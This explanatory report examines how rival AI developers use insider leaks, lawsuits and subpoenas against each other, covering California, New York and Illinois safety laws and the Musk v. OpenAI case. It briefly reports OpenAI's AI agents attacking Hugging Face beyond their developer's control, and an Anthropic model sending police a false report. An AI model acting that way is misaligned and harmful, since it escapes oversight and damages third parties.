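# Rival AI developers and insider accusations: solicited leaks, strategic claims and how to screen them

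## What AI developers stand to gain from a rival's breach

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and compete for the same customers, engineers and investors. They have also made safety commitments, public or mutual promises about how they will test, secure, release or pause their models. News that one developer has broken such a promise tends to help its rivals, so each has a motive to find and publicise others' breaches, and sometimes to exaggerate or invent them. These companies are also among the few organisations with the expertise to recognise a breach.

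Most outsiders lack the expertise to evaluate an AI developer's conduct. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) observed that they often cannot assess whether a developer's actions match its stated principles. They wanted better tools for answering questions such as how one developer can verify that a competitor is not cutting corners to get ahead.

Insiders, meaning current or former employees, contractors or board members with first-hand knowledge, hold much of the evidence. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. Insiders leak when they disclose confidential information without authority, whatever the purpose or recipient, and the same act can be both whistleblowing and a leak. A claim of wrongdoing is a competitor-sourced allegation if a rival makes, pays for, solicits or spreads it, even if an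 honest insider made it first.

### From voluntary promises to state law

In 2023, leading developers made safety promises to the White House. Alex Bores, the New York Assemblymember behind that state's AI safety law, said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that the companies had failed to live up to the spirit of those promises because they were skipping proper safety checks and releasing models without public safety cards. The major developers also published their own safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and how they respond, but a company could rewrite its framework whenever it liked.

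*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by a working group that the governor had asked for advice, recommended a "trust but verify" approach and named whistleblower protection as one of its main instruments. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, followed that September. Its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework, comply with it, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They may not make materially false statements about their compliance. A developer still chooses most of what it promises and may revise the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, but breaking a promise in its current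 framework now violates state law.

New York and Illinois copied much of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, adds a yearly independent audit. The three laws differ most in whom an insider may safely tell.

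| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Whom a protected employee may tell | Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate | No whistleblower section | The same, plus the state emergency management agency |
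| Where any member of the public may report a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency |
| Developer's deadline for reporting its own incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

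The protection for insiders is narrower than the table suggests. In California and Illinois it covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who discovers a skipped test has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrowing to late amendments. New York's original bill protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers, but the final version dropped the whole section (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Phillips-Robins and Singer think the likely reason is that New York's existing whistleblower law may already apply (*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, 2026).

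Neither whistleblower section lists a competitor or a journalist among the people an employee may tell. Illinois also amended its general Whistleblower Act to bar retaliation against an employee who discloses a violation of the new AI law in good faith, but that clause does not specify who may receive the disclosure. A court would have to decide whether it protects an employee who went to a newspaper or a rival.

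A rival can file an incident report itself, because all three states must accept reports from any member of the public. The report need contain only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The reporter need not disclose an employer or an interest in the outcome. But the reports cover only critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A developer's failure to run a test it had promised would not normally count. A rival that wants action on a broken promise like that has to persuade an attorney general, because only an attorney general can sue for a breach under any of these laws.

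Officials must review the reports that developers file about themselves, and they *may* review reports from the public. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that neither California nor New York has set out how to analyse incident reports. Reports are also exempt from public records laws. This protects trade secrets and frightened employees, but it also means that a competitor hoping to embarrass a rival gains little from reporting to officials and has a reason to prefer the press.

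So far, allegations under SB 53 have surfaced in the press. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, that OpenAI had broken the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed the claim. In September the group accused OpenAI again, over its Astra models, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, but the heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited unfair competition and nuisance law, not SB 53. The case concerns a July cyberattack by OpenAI's own AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. By OpenAI's account, it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face, another company in the industry, told it days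 later.

### What exposure is worth

A competitor that exposes a breach gains from something other than the fines, which are too small to matter much to a large developer. Axios (2026) put Anthropic's revenue at $30 billion a year in April, and at that rate the company takes in $1 million in under twenty minutes.

The most obvious thing a developer can gain from a rival's breach is customers. In spring 2026, after a run of trouble at Anthropic, OpenAI courted frustrated developers and pitched itself as the steadier choice. A reputation for principle also attracts users. Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon helped send its Claude app briefly to the top of the US App Store, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026). Neither episode involved a proven breach of a safety commitment, so they show only that customers can move quickly in response to a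 company's reputation.

Investors matter more than usual now because OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses are sound while assuring governments that their models are not an unacceptable risk. An accusation of broken safety promises damages both efforts just as investors are setting a price.

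The evidence that a rival's breach helps a developer recruit is weaker. Axios (2026) reported in February that experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were warning of the dangers of their own technology, and that some were quitting in protest. It is reasonable to infer that a competitor with a cleaner record could more easily hire people who leave over safety, but this does not establish that anyone has exposed a rival in order to recruit.

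A developer may also gain if a breach delays its rival's releases. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some model work after finding that Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the split could put the two companies on different release schedules. The pause was voluntary, and two weeks later OpenAI announced that Astra would soon be out, so any lead it gave Anthropic was short. A regulator's order could delay a release for much longer, but the three state laws provide only for fines when a developer breaks its framework, and New York removed a proposed ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risks. A rival that wants to slow a competitor down would do better to seek a court injunction or a stricter law. In Massachusetts,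 Anthropic backed a bill requiring independent testing every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a milder one, Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). A documented breach at one company helps whoever is arguing for the stricter bill.

A rival's breach also gives a developer an excuse to relax its own safety commitments. Axios (2026) reported that when Anthropic softened the central pledge of its safety framework in February 2026, it argued that one company's unilateral promises cannot last when competitors have no such constraints. That may well be right, but the argument gets stronger every time someone shows a competitor behaving badly. Under SB 53, a developer could use it as the published justification for weakening its own framework.

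Developers that publicise a rival's breach risk inviting questions about their own conduct, since none of them has a clean record. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which several nonprofits brought against five developers, lists OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face alongside a false report sent to the Philadelphia police by an Anthropic model.

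### Soliciting, amplifying and accusing

A developer can act on these motives in ways that differ in their legal status and in how much they distort the evidence. One way is to *solicit leaks*, for example by offering a competitor's safety tester a consulting fee in return for unpublished test results. The documents may be genuine, but the developer has induced a breach of confidence and probably chosen which documents to ask for.

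A developer can *amplify claims that nobody has checked*. Suppose a competitor's lobbyists had presented the Midas Project's February allegation to legislators as a proven violation before any court or official had ruled on it. The lobbyists would not have invented the allegation, but they would have hidden that it was unproven, and probably also their own role in passing it on.

A developer can also *make a strategic accusation* itself, choosing the timing or framing for advantage. A borderline example came in early 2026, after OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attacked OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in an angry message to Anthropic's staff, which leaked. The rivalry and the timing suggest a strategic motive, but Amodei was writing to employees and did not publish the message himself,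 so it is weak evidence of a campaign. Elon Musk's dispute with OpenAI, in which the accuser also owns a competitor, is a much fuller example.

### Why motive does not settle truth

A self-interested accuser can still be right. A rival with a strong motive will search harder for a breach than a neutral party would, and it usually gains more from a true accusation than a false one, because a true one survives investigation. The rival's motive affects how much weight its unsupported word deserves, but not whether the breach happened.

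A rival's bad motive can make its accusation worthless as evidence, but it does not show that the accused developer is innocent. An example with invented numbers illustrates this. If one developer in ten is in breach (the base rate), and a rival accuses 80 per cent of those in breach and 20 per cent of those that are not, an accusation raises the probability of a breach from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent. If the rival is so eager that it accuses 80 per cent of both groups, its accusation carries no information and the probability stays at 10 per cent.

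An accuser's motive also matters less when others can easily check the claim. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had promised to publish certain risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. Anyone can look for the missing documents, so it hardly matters who first noticed their absence. Motive matters more when the claim is that a company ignored a warning in an internal meeting, because others have only the accuser's word until records or other witnesses turn up.

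The opposite error is to dismiss a report by claiming that a rival is behind it. With so few leading developers, nearly every true accusation against one helps the others, so the fact that a competitor benefits reveals almost nothing about whether it was involved. Yet the accused company risks little by making the claim, and an insider can hardly disprove it because nobody can document the absence of a hidden sponsor. If the claim works, employees learn that speaking up will get them a reputation as someone's agent, and the public loses its best witnesses. California's SB 53 avoids this error because protection depends on whether the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the information revealed a danger or a violation, regardless of the employee's other motives or any benefit to a competitor.

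Five questions help to keep motive and truth apart in any particular case:

1. **Who paid or pushed?** Money is the obvious link, but a rival can also supply a lawyer, a journalist's phone number or a job.
2. **What exactly did the accuser allege?** "OpenAI did not publish this assessment" is a claim someone can test. "OpenAI is reckless" is not.
3. **What did anyone later establish?** A settlement, a resignation or a burst of coverage can follow a false claim as easily as a true one.
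4. **Who checked it, and with what evidence?** Independent corroboration means support that does not trace back to the original accuser. Ten articles that rest on one leaked memo are still one source.
5. **What did the accusation cost the accuser?** A company that loses nothing when its claim collapses has little reason to check the next one. An employee may lose a career over a claim that holds up.

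## Elon Musk, OpenAI and the testimony of OpenAI's insiders

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and sued it in 2024, when he owned a competitor. In sworn testimony for the lawsuit, former OpenAI leaders questioned the honesty of its chief executive, Sam Altman. Over the same period, people connected to Musk circulated a file of unsubstantiated personal allegations about Altman, and Musk publicly rejected an official finding about the death of a former OpenAI researcher. Much of the evidence, both good and bad, therefore reached the public through Musk.

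### A lawsuit from a competitor

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In early 2018 he proposed taking control of it or folding it into Tesla. The other founders refused, and he left the board that February. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. He sued in a California state court in February 2024 and again in federal court that August. He alleged that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had taken his money for a charity and then turned the charity into a business.

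The disputed promise was broader than most safety commitments. The Hill's *Judge rejects Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI harassment claims* reported that Musk's complaint alleged Altman had won his support by promising to focus on AI safety. But the claims that reached trial concerned whether OpenAI had to remain a charity, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled that AI's danger to human survival was outside the trial's scope. The court did not have to decide whether OpenAI had skipped a safety test or released a dangerous model.

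OpenAI and Altman denied ever promising to stay a nonprofit forever. They argued that Musk knew this and sued because he could not have sole control. Some of the evidence helped them. In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that, in doing so, she noted signs Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

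xAI stood to gain a lot if Musk won. He wanted about $150 billion in damages, an order unwinding OpenAI's for-profit structure, and Altman's removal from the board. In April 2026 he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity, which made it harder to argue that he was suing for the money. It changed little for xAI, because the other two demands would have thrown its competitor into disorder whoever received the damages. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, quoted a Fortune colleague, Jeremy Kahn, who had long assumed that the lawsuit itself was the point, whether or not Musk won.

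OpenAI countersued in April 2025, accusing Musk of hurting its fundraising with misleading attacks in the media and a sham takeover bid. Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit and promised to withdraw the offer if OpenAI halted its conversion. Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaims in August 2025, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). She decided only that the allegations were sufficient to proceed, and she postponed any trial of them until after Musk's own claims.

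### What the insiders said

Twelve former OpenAI employees filed an amicus brief in Musk's case against OpenAI in April 2025. Such a brief lets people who are not parties to a case give the court their views. They wrote that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. One called Altman a person of low integrity who had lied to employees about his role in making departing staff sign lifelong promises not to criticise the company. The twelve could not collect damages, so they had less to gain from the case than Musk did, although their brief helped his side.

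The following month OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit's control over the business. It cited discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee it as a charity. California's attorney general had declined to join Musk's suit a few weeks earlier, so regulators seem to have obtained this concession without taking Musk's side. It is unknown whether the former employees' brief influenced anyone.

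People inside OpenAI had complained about Altman before the lawsuit. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on memos that OpenAI staff had compiled, including co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reported that the memos described a series of alleged deceptions and manipulations, and that some board members took them as proof that Altman could not be trusted. The board fired him in November 2023 and reinstated him within a week, after much of the staff threatened to leave.

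Sutskever and Amodei both went on to found AI companies, so any new accusation from either man would come from a competitor. But they compiled these memos while they still worked at OpenAI, so commercial rivalry is unlikely to explain them, though office politics might.

The evidence of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, has a similar strength. According to a Reuters report from the trial in The Standard, she sent Altman a memo in September 2022 that only he could read. xAI did not yet exist, so she cannot have written it to help Musk's company. The memo is also fairly mild. The passages Reuters quoted describe constant panic, chaos and a habit of doing everything at once, but contain no accusation of lying.

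She went further in a sworn video deposition. When a lawyer asked whether, by autumn 2023, she had thought Altman was honest, she paused for a long time and answered, "Not always." She added that he had undermined her work and set other executives against one another. Sutskever testified that he had spent more than a year collecting examples of Altman's failings as a leader. Former board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley described the decision to dismiss Altman.

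While cross-examining Altman, Musk's lawyer cited comments from eight witnesses who said that Altman had misled or lied to others. One of the eight was Musk, who was suing Altman. OpenAI's former leaders were not wholly independent of one another either, since Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had all taken part in the decision to remove Altman. Their agreement still deserves considerable weight because they testified under oath, OpenAI's lawyers could challenge them, and they had dealt with Altman directly.

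OpenAI called its own witnesses. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, said that Altman had been honest in all of their direct dealings. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after Altman's return, testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest. Trial documents showed that Altman had billions of dollars invested in companies that worked with OpenAI. Altman said that he generally recused himself from decisions where he might have a conflict, and that he believed he was honest and trustworthy in business. Achiam's and Taylor's accounts may be compatible with Murati's, because they were describing different dealings with Altman. OpenAI's lawyers also pointed out that the vast majority of staff had signed a letter calling for Altman's reinstatement. The letter shows how much support he had, but most signatories would have had no way of knowing what he had told the board.

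At the trial, Musk also faced questions about his own company, and he conceded under cross-examination that xAI had "partly" used distillation (training one model on another's outputs) with OpenAI's models. A rival that makes accusations in court must also answer questions there, which it can avoid by making them through the press.

### A verdict about timing

Three days before jury selection, Gonzalez Rogers let Musk drop his fraud claims. Fortune (2026) reported that this left two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk's lawyers kept Altman's honesty at the centre of their case, although neither claim is itself an accusation of lying. OpenAI's counsel answered that Musk was attacking a competitor and told the jurors to ask who was telling the truth, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* (2024).

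On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued after the statute of limitations expired. Their role was advisory, so the final decision belonged to Judge Gonzalez Rogers. She adopted their finding the same day and dismissed the claims as untimely, along with a related claim that Microsoft had aided OpenAI's alleged breach. The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form (The Decoder, 2026), so they did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken a promise to remain a charity or whether Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves.

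The cutoff dates for the three claims were 5 August 2021, 14 November 2021 and 5 August 2022, according to Devtake, a small technology site. The earliest is exactly three years before Musk filed his federal suit. The dates are only weak evidence of his motive. If he had grounds to sue by those dates, as the jury found, he waited until he owned a competitor to sue. That delay is consistent with OpenAI's account that a rival was using the courts for advantage, but also with Musk growing angrier as OpenAI became richer.

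Gonzalez Rogers's earlier comments are the closest thing to a judicial opinion on the merits, and they were undecided. In March 2025 she called it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust had existed, and described the emails Musk relied on as highly suggestive but insufficient for an injunction. When she sent the case to trial in January 2026, she wrote that the evidence was unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

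Both sides have claimed more than the verdict supports. Musk called it a "calendar technicality", a loaded but recognisable description. He added that nobody following the case closely could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, as the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported. No court has found that. OpenAI's web page about the dispute presents the verdict as a sign that Musk's lawsuits are baseless and credits the jurors with carefully weighing all the evidence. The jurors did hear all the evidence, but they ruled only on when the time limit for suing had expired.

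Musk announced within a day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge". His chances look poor, because whether he sued in time was a question of fact and the judge said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said that such findings are very rarely open to appeal. Even if Musk won on the deadline, another court would still have to decide the merits.

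Musk may get a hearing sooner on a different part of the case, his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. In July he won an order that could lead the court to consider them, according to Swift and Wilts (2026) in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*. xAI filed an appeal the same month in its separate trade secret suit against OpenAI, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

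### The opposition research on Altman

The New Yorker article that described the memos came out on 6 April 2026, three weeks before jury selection. It also reported that intermediaries directly connected to Musk, at least one of whom he had paid, had been circulating dozens of pages of opposition research on Altman. Gizmodo's *In Letter, OpenAI Reportedly Says Elon Musk and Meta Are Coordinating 'Attacks'* reproduced the passage. The file listed shell companies associated with Altman and the contact details of people close to him, and it contained unsubstantiated personal allegations. One intermediary claimed that someone was tracking Altman's flights.

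Later accounts made Musk's role sound more certain than that passage did. Russell's *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial* says Musk had hired investigators to compile the research. OpenAI wrote to officials that he was "directing the circulation" of false allegations, and its web page now refers to a smear campaign led by him. All of this may be true, but the passage shows only that people close to Musk, at least one of them on his payroll at some point, were circulating the file. It does not establish who commissioned the research or what Musk knew of its contents.

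A file like this lacks the safeguards that made the trial testimony useful. Murati gave her evidence under her own name and under oath. The people who compiled the file were not under oath, and a journalist who received it could not tell what they had left out. Altman could hardly respond in public without spreading the allegations further.

### OpenAI's letter and its claims about Zuckerberg

OpenAI responded the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, in a letter to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Bonta and Jennings had negotiated the October 2025 agreements under which OpenAI restructured, and Kwon argued that Musk was trying to undermine those agreements.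 He also warned that Musk's attacks would put advanced AI in the hands of competitors who "spurn any responsibility for safety", according to a report by The Hill that the blog Spiegelstuff (2026) reposted.

Kwon also accused Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Meta, of colluding with Musk as Musk looked for incriminating information on Altman. The public evidence for this is thin. In text messages from 2025, Musk asked Zuckerberg whether he would consider joining a bid for OpenAI's intellectual property, and Zuckerberg suggested that they talk by phone. The messages do not show that Zuckerberg agreed to join the bid, and they have nothing to do with research into Altman's private life.

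Spokespeople for Musk and Meta did not immediately respond when Russell asked about the letter, and Gizmodo had received no answer from xAI or Meta when it published. Bonta's office said it was reviewing the letter and declined to comment further.

OpenAI's letter accused two of its competitors, and the company sent it three weeks before a trial in which it was a defendant, so Kwon's accusations need checking as much as Musk's do. Those circumstances don't make the letter improper, and American antitrust law largely protects companies that take complaints to officials or courts, even to gain an advantage. The reported circulation of the file was reasonable for officials to look into, but the same letter also alleged a conspiracy with Zuckerberg, for which there was much less evidence.

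Kwon was also vague about what he was denying. He called the allegations Musk was spreading in the press "false and wholly unfounded", and cited the New Yorker article. But that article was persuasive mainly because of memos that OpenAI's own executives had compiled. An official who read only the letter could easily have concluded that those memos were part of Musk's campaign.

### The death of Suchir Balaji

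San Francisco's medical examiner found that Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, died by suicide in November 2024, and the police found no evidence of foul play. Shortly before his death, Balaji had publicly accused OpenAI of violating copyright. His parents do not accept the official finding and have commissioned their own reviews. Lichtenberg and Roytburg (2025), in *Elon Musk escalates feud with Sam Altman by reviving baseless conspiracy theory*, reported that the doors of Balaji's apartment were locked from the inside, that investigators found no sign of another person, and that the outside expert the family hired had not visited the scene.

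In September 2025 the broadcaster Tucker Carlson questioned Altman about Balaji's death in an interview. Hours later Musk declared on social media that Balaji had been murdered. Carlson and Balaji's family had already made that claim in public, but Musk, as a competitor, was in a very different position from grieving parents who doubted an official account. He repeated the claim as fact to an enormous audience while suing the company it implicated, and he disregarded the findings of the only officials who had investigated.

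### Sorting the claims

The support for these allegations varies enormously, and OpenAI made some of the weaker ones. Someone following the dispute through headlines would have seen them all as one story about whether to trust Altman.

| Claim | What supports it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Murati did not always think Altman was honest | Her deposition | Sworn |
| Sutskever collected examples of Altman's failings for more than a year | His testimony | Sworn |
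| Altman had large investments in companies that worked with OpenAI | Trial documents | Documented; he says he generally recused himself |
| Musk asked Zuckerberg about a joint bid for OpenAI's intellectual property | Text messages | Documented |
| OpenAI broke a binding promise to remain a charity | Early emails and Musk's testimony | Disputed; no court has decided |
| Altman lied to staff about the agreements for departing employees | A former employee's statement to the court | Disputed; Altman denies misleading people in business |
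| Musk directed the circulation of the research file | The New Yorker's report on his intermediaries | Disputed in part; the link to Musk is reported, his direction of it is not proven |
| Musk and Zuckerberg colluded to gather damaging material on Altman | Texts about a bid, which concern something else | Unsupported |
| The personal allegations in the file | Nothing that substantiates them | Unsupported |
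| Someone murdered Balaji | The family's doubts and reviews | Unsupported; the medical examiner and police found otherwise |

"Sworn" means only that a named person accepted a legal penalty for lying and faced questions from the other side. That person can still be mistaken or resentful. Murati's answer is good evidence of what she thought in 2023, weaker evidence that Altman lied on any given occasion, and hardly any evidence that OpenAI broke a safety commitment, which the lawyer had not asked her about.

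The mixture of testimony and rumour harmed Altman. He could answer Murati's testimony with his own and Taylor's, but he had no comparable answer to a file that strangers were passing around in private, or to an interviewer who told him on air that a former employee of his had been murdered. People who had read both the testimony and the rumours may also have judged him more harshly than the testimony alone would justify.

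It harmed the insiders by letting OpenAI give all its accusers the same answer. During the trial, its lead lawyer told reporters that Musk's team had resorted to "character assassination" instead of showing evidence. That would have been a fair description of the research file, but much of what the jury heard about Altman's character came from people who had worked beside him, and some of it dated from before Musk had a competing company. Balaji's complaint suffered differently, because public argument about him now centres on how he died rather than on his specific allegation about copyright, which others could test against the law and OpenAI's training data.

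OpenAI also suspected that people outside the case had links to Musk, and it looked for evidence by subpoenaing nonprofits that had criticised it.

The insiders also depended on Musk to bring their testimony to court, and he sued too late. The court dismissed the case without deciding whether OpenAI had broken its promise, and the testimony led to no finding about Altman. But without the suit, the public might never have heard Murati's deposition. Few former employees could afford years of litigation against a company valued at $852 billion. Musk was a rival with both the money and a grudge, and his suit put OpenAI's leaders under oath. James Rubinowitz, a trial lawyer quoted in The Standard, said that OpenAI had won but left the worst documentary evidence about its governance permanently in the public record, where investors can read it.

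## Claims that AI safety critics are fronts for rival developers

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits because it suspected that Elon Musk or Meta was behind their criticism. Anthropic's opponents make a similar charge about safety groups that share its views on regulation. Reporters have linked an AI-written news site and anonymous social media accounts to contractors for a political network that OpenAI's president helps fund.

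A front group presents itself as independent while a hidden sponsor funds or directs it. Calling a critic a rival's front therefore combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence. *Funding* concerns who pays for the critic's work and whether the critic has disclosed it. *Coordination* means that the critic and the rival planned something together, such as the timing of a complaint, and didn't just reach the same conclusion separately. *Control* means that the rival can decide what the critic says or stop the criticism. *Accuracy* concerns whether the criticism is correct, which it can be even if a rival funds and controls the critic.

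### What OpenAI demanded

Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time staff, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI. It was also campaigning for SB 53, a bill then before California's legislature. In early August 2025 OpenAI served two subpoenas, one to Encode and one to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

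Jason Kwon of OpenAI later published the nine requests, and the blogger thezvi transcribed them in *OpenAI #15*. Six concerned Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg, the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit that warns about AI risk) or the February 2025 bid for OpenAI. In the other three, which had no such limit, OpenAI asked for the name of every funder, with amounts and dates, and for all of Encode's documents about OpenAI's governance or structure and about SB 53.

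The demand for funders' names at least fits the stated purpose, since a rival could have passed money through an intermediary. The demand about SB 53 is much harder to justify. OpenAI could have asked only about Musk's involvement with the bill, but it asked for everything about it and mentioned Musk as an example. Kwon answered that "all" is standard language, which the two sides' lawyers then negotiate down. Civil litigation often works that way, but a group with three employees has to pay for the negotiation, and this one was in the middle of a legislative campaign.

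Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, received a similar subpoena in Oklahoma, and so did his organisation. OpenAI asked him for all his funding sources and all his documents about its governance, but not about SB 53. Johnston said complying would have meant handing over, in effect, a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. Those former employees may have talked to him because they expected OpenAI not to find out.

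The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* named other recipients, including the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, the Future of Life Institute and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that the groups called the demands overly broad and described them as legal intimidation.

### What OpenAI suspected and what it found

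Kwon said that Encode had been quick to support Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that Ann O'Leary, an attorney for the company, accused the groups of dodging the question of who was really funding them.

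It was reasonable to ask whether a rival was behind the critics, given Musk's messages to Zuckerberg about a joint bid. Technology companies have also secretly paid for advocacy before, and Oracle once exposed groups that Microsoft funded. But OpenAI had little reason to suspect these particular groups beyond their opposition to its restructuring. Twelve former employees who had filed their own brief also opposed it. Six of the seven nonprofits had no part in the lawsuit, and the seventh, Encode, had only filed a brief, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*.

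Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode, had never spoken to it and was not behind SB 53. Johnston said if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have replied "man I wish". The San Francisco Foundation also denied receiving Musk's money. Encode objected to handing over its private communications, and Calvin says OpenAI never responded to the objection. Kwon, by contrast, says the two sides' lawyers dealt with each other civilly, and that Encode's counsel denied having some of the material and refused to respond to other requests. He conceded that discovery had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered.

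There is no public evidence that Musk or Meta funded, coordinated with or controlled Encode or the Midas Project. Either group could still have had a hidden donor, because OpenAI never obtained the full lists it wanted. But OpenAI made the accusation, and it could use court subpoenas to look for evidence. A judge could assess the accuracy of the legal arguments in Encode's brief without knowing who had paid for it, and legislators could check claims about SB 53 by reading it.

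Calvin also said that a magistrate judge had chastised OpenAI for how it conducted discovery more broadly in the Musk case. Some of OpenAI's critics treated this as a ruling against the nonprofit subpoenas, which is more than Calvin claimed. No court seems to have decided whether OpenAI was entitled to Encode's documents.

The subpoenas harmed the groups even though OpenAI was not suing them. Particle News reported that some groups said insurers had refused to cover them and legal work had slowed them down. Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life. A larger organisation could have coped more easily, so the tactic does the most harm to critics with the least money, who are also the least likely to be backed by a billionaire.

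Some of the most persuasive criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his whole career at risk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He agreed that Musk wanted to harm OpenAI and had wide influence, but warned the company against becoming a frightening power. Achiam was not hostile to OpenAI's leadership, and later testified in Altman's favour. Helen Toner, a former board member, praised some of OpenAI's safety work but objected to what she called dishonesty and intimidation in its policy work.

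### Anthropic and regulatory capture

Anthropic faces a different version of the charge, that safety groups and safety laws serve its commercial interests. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to benefit itself, for instance by supporting requirements that smaller competitors cannot afford. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and pointed to the revenue threshold in SB 53, which the company had supported.

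That reply is fairly strong on SB 53 but weaker as a general defence. Fixed costs such as a yearly audit hurt a developer that has just crossed the revenue threshold more than they hurt Anthropic, which could therefore sincerely want a rule and still profit from it.

In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Because the sponsorship is public, the group is not a front, though voters may still want to know about the money when they see its advertisements.

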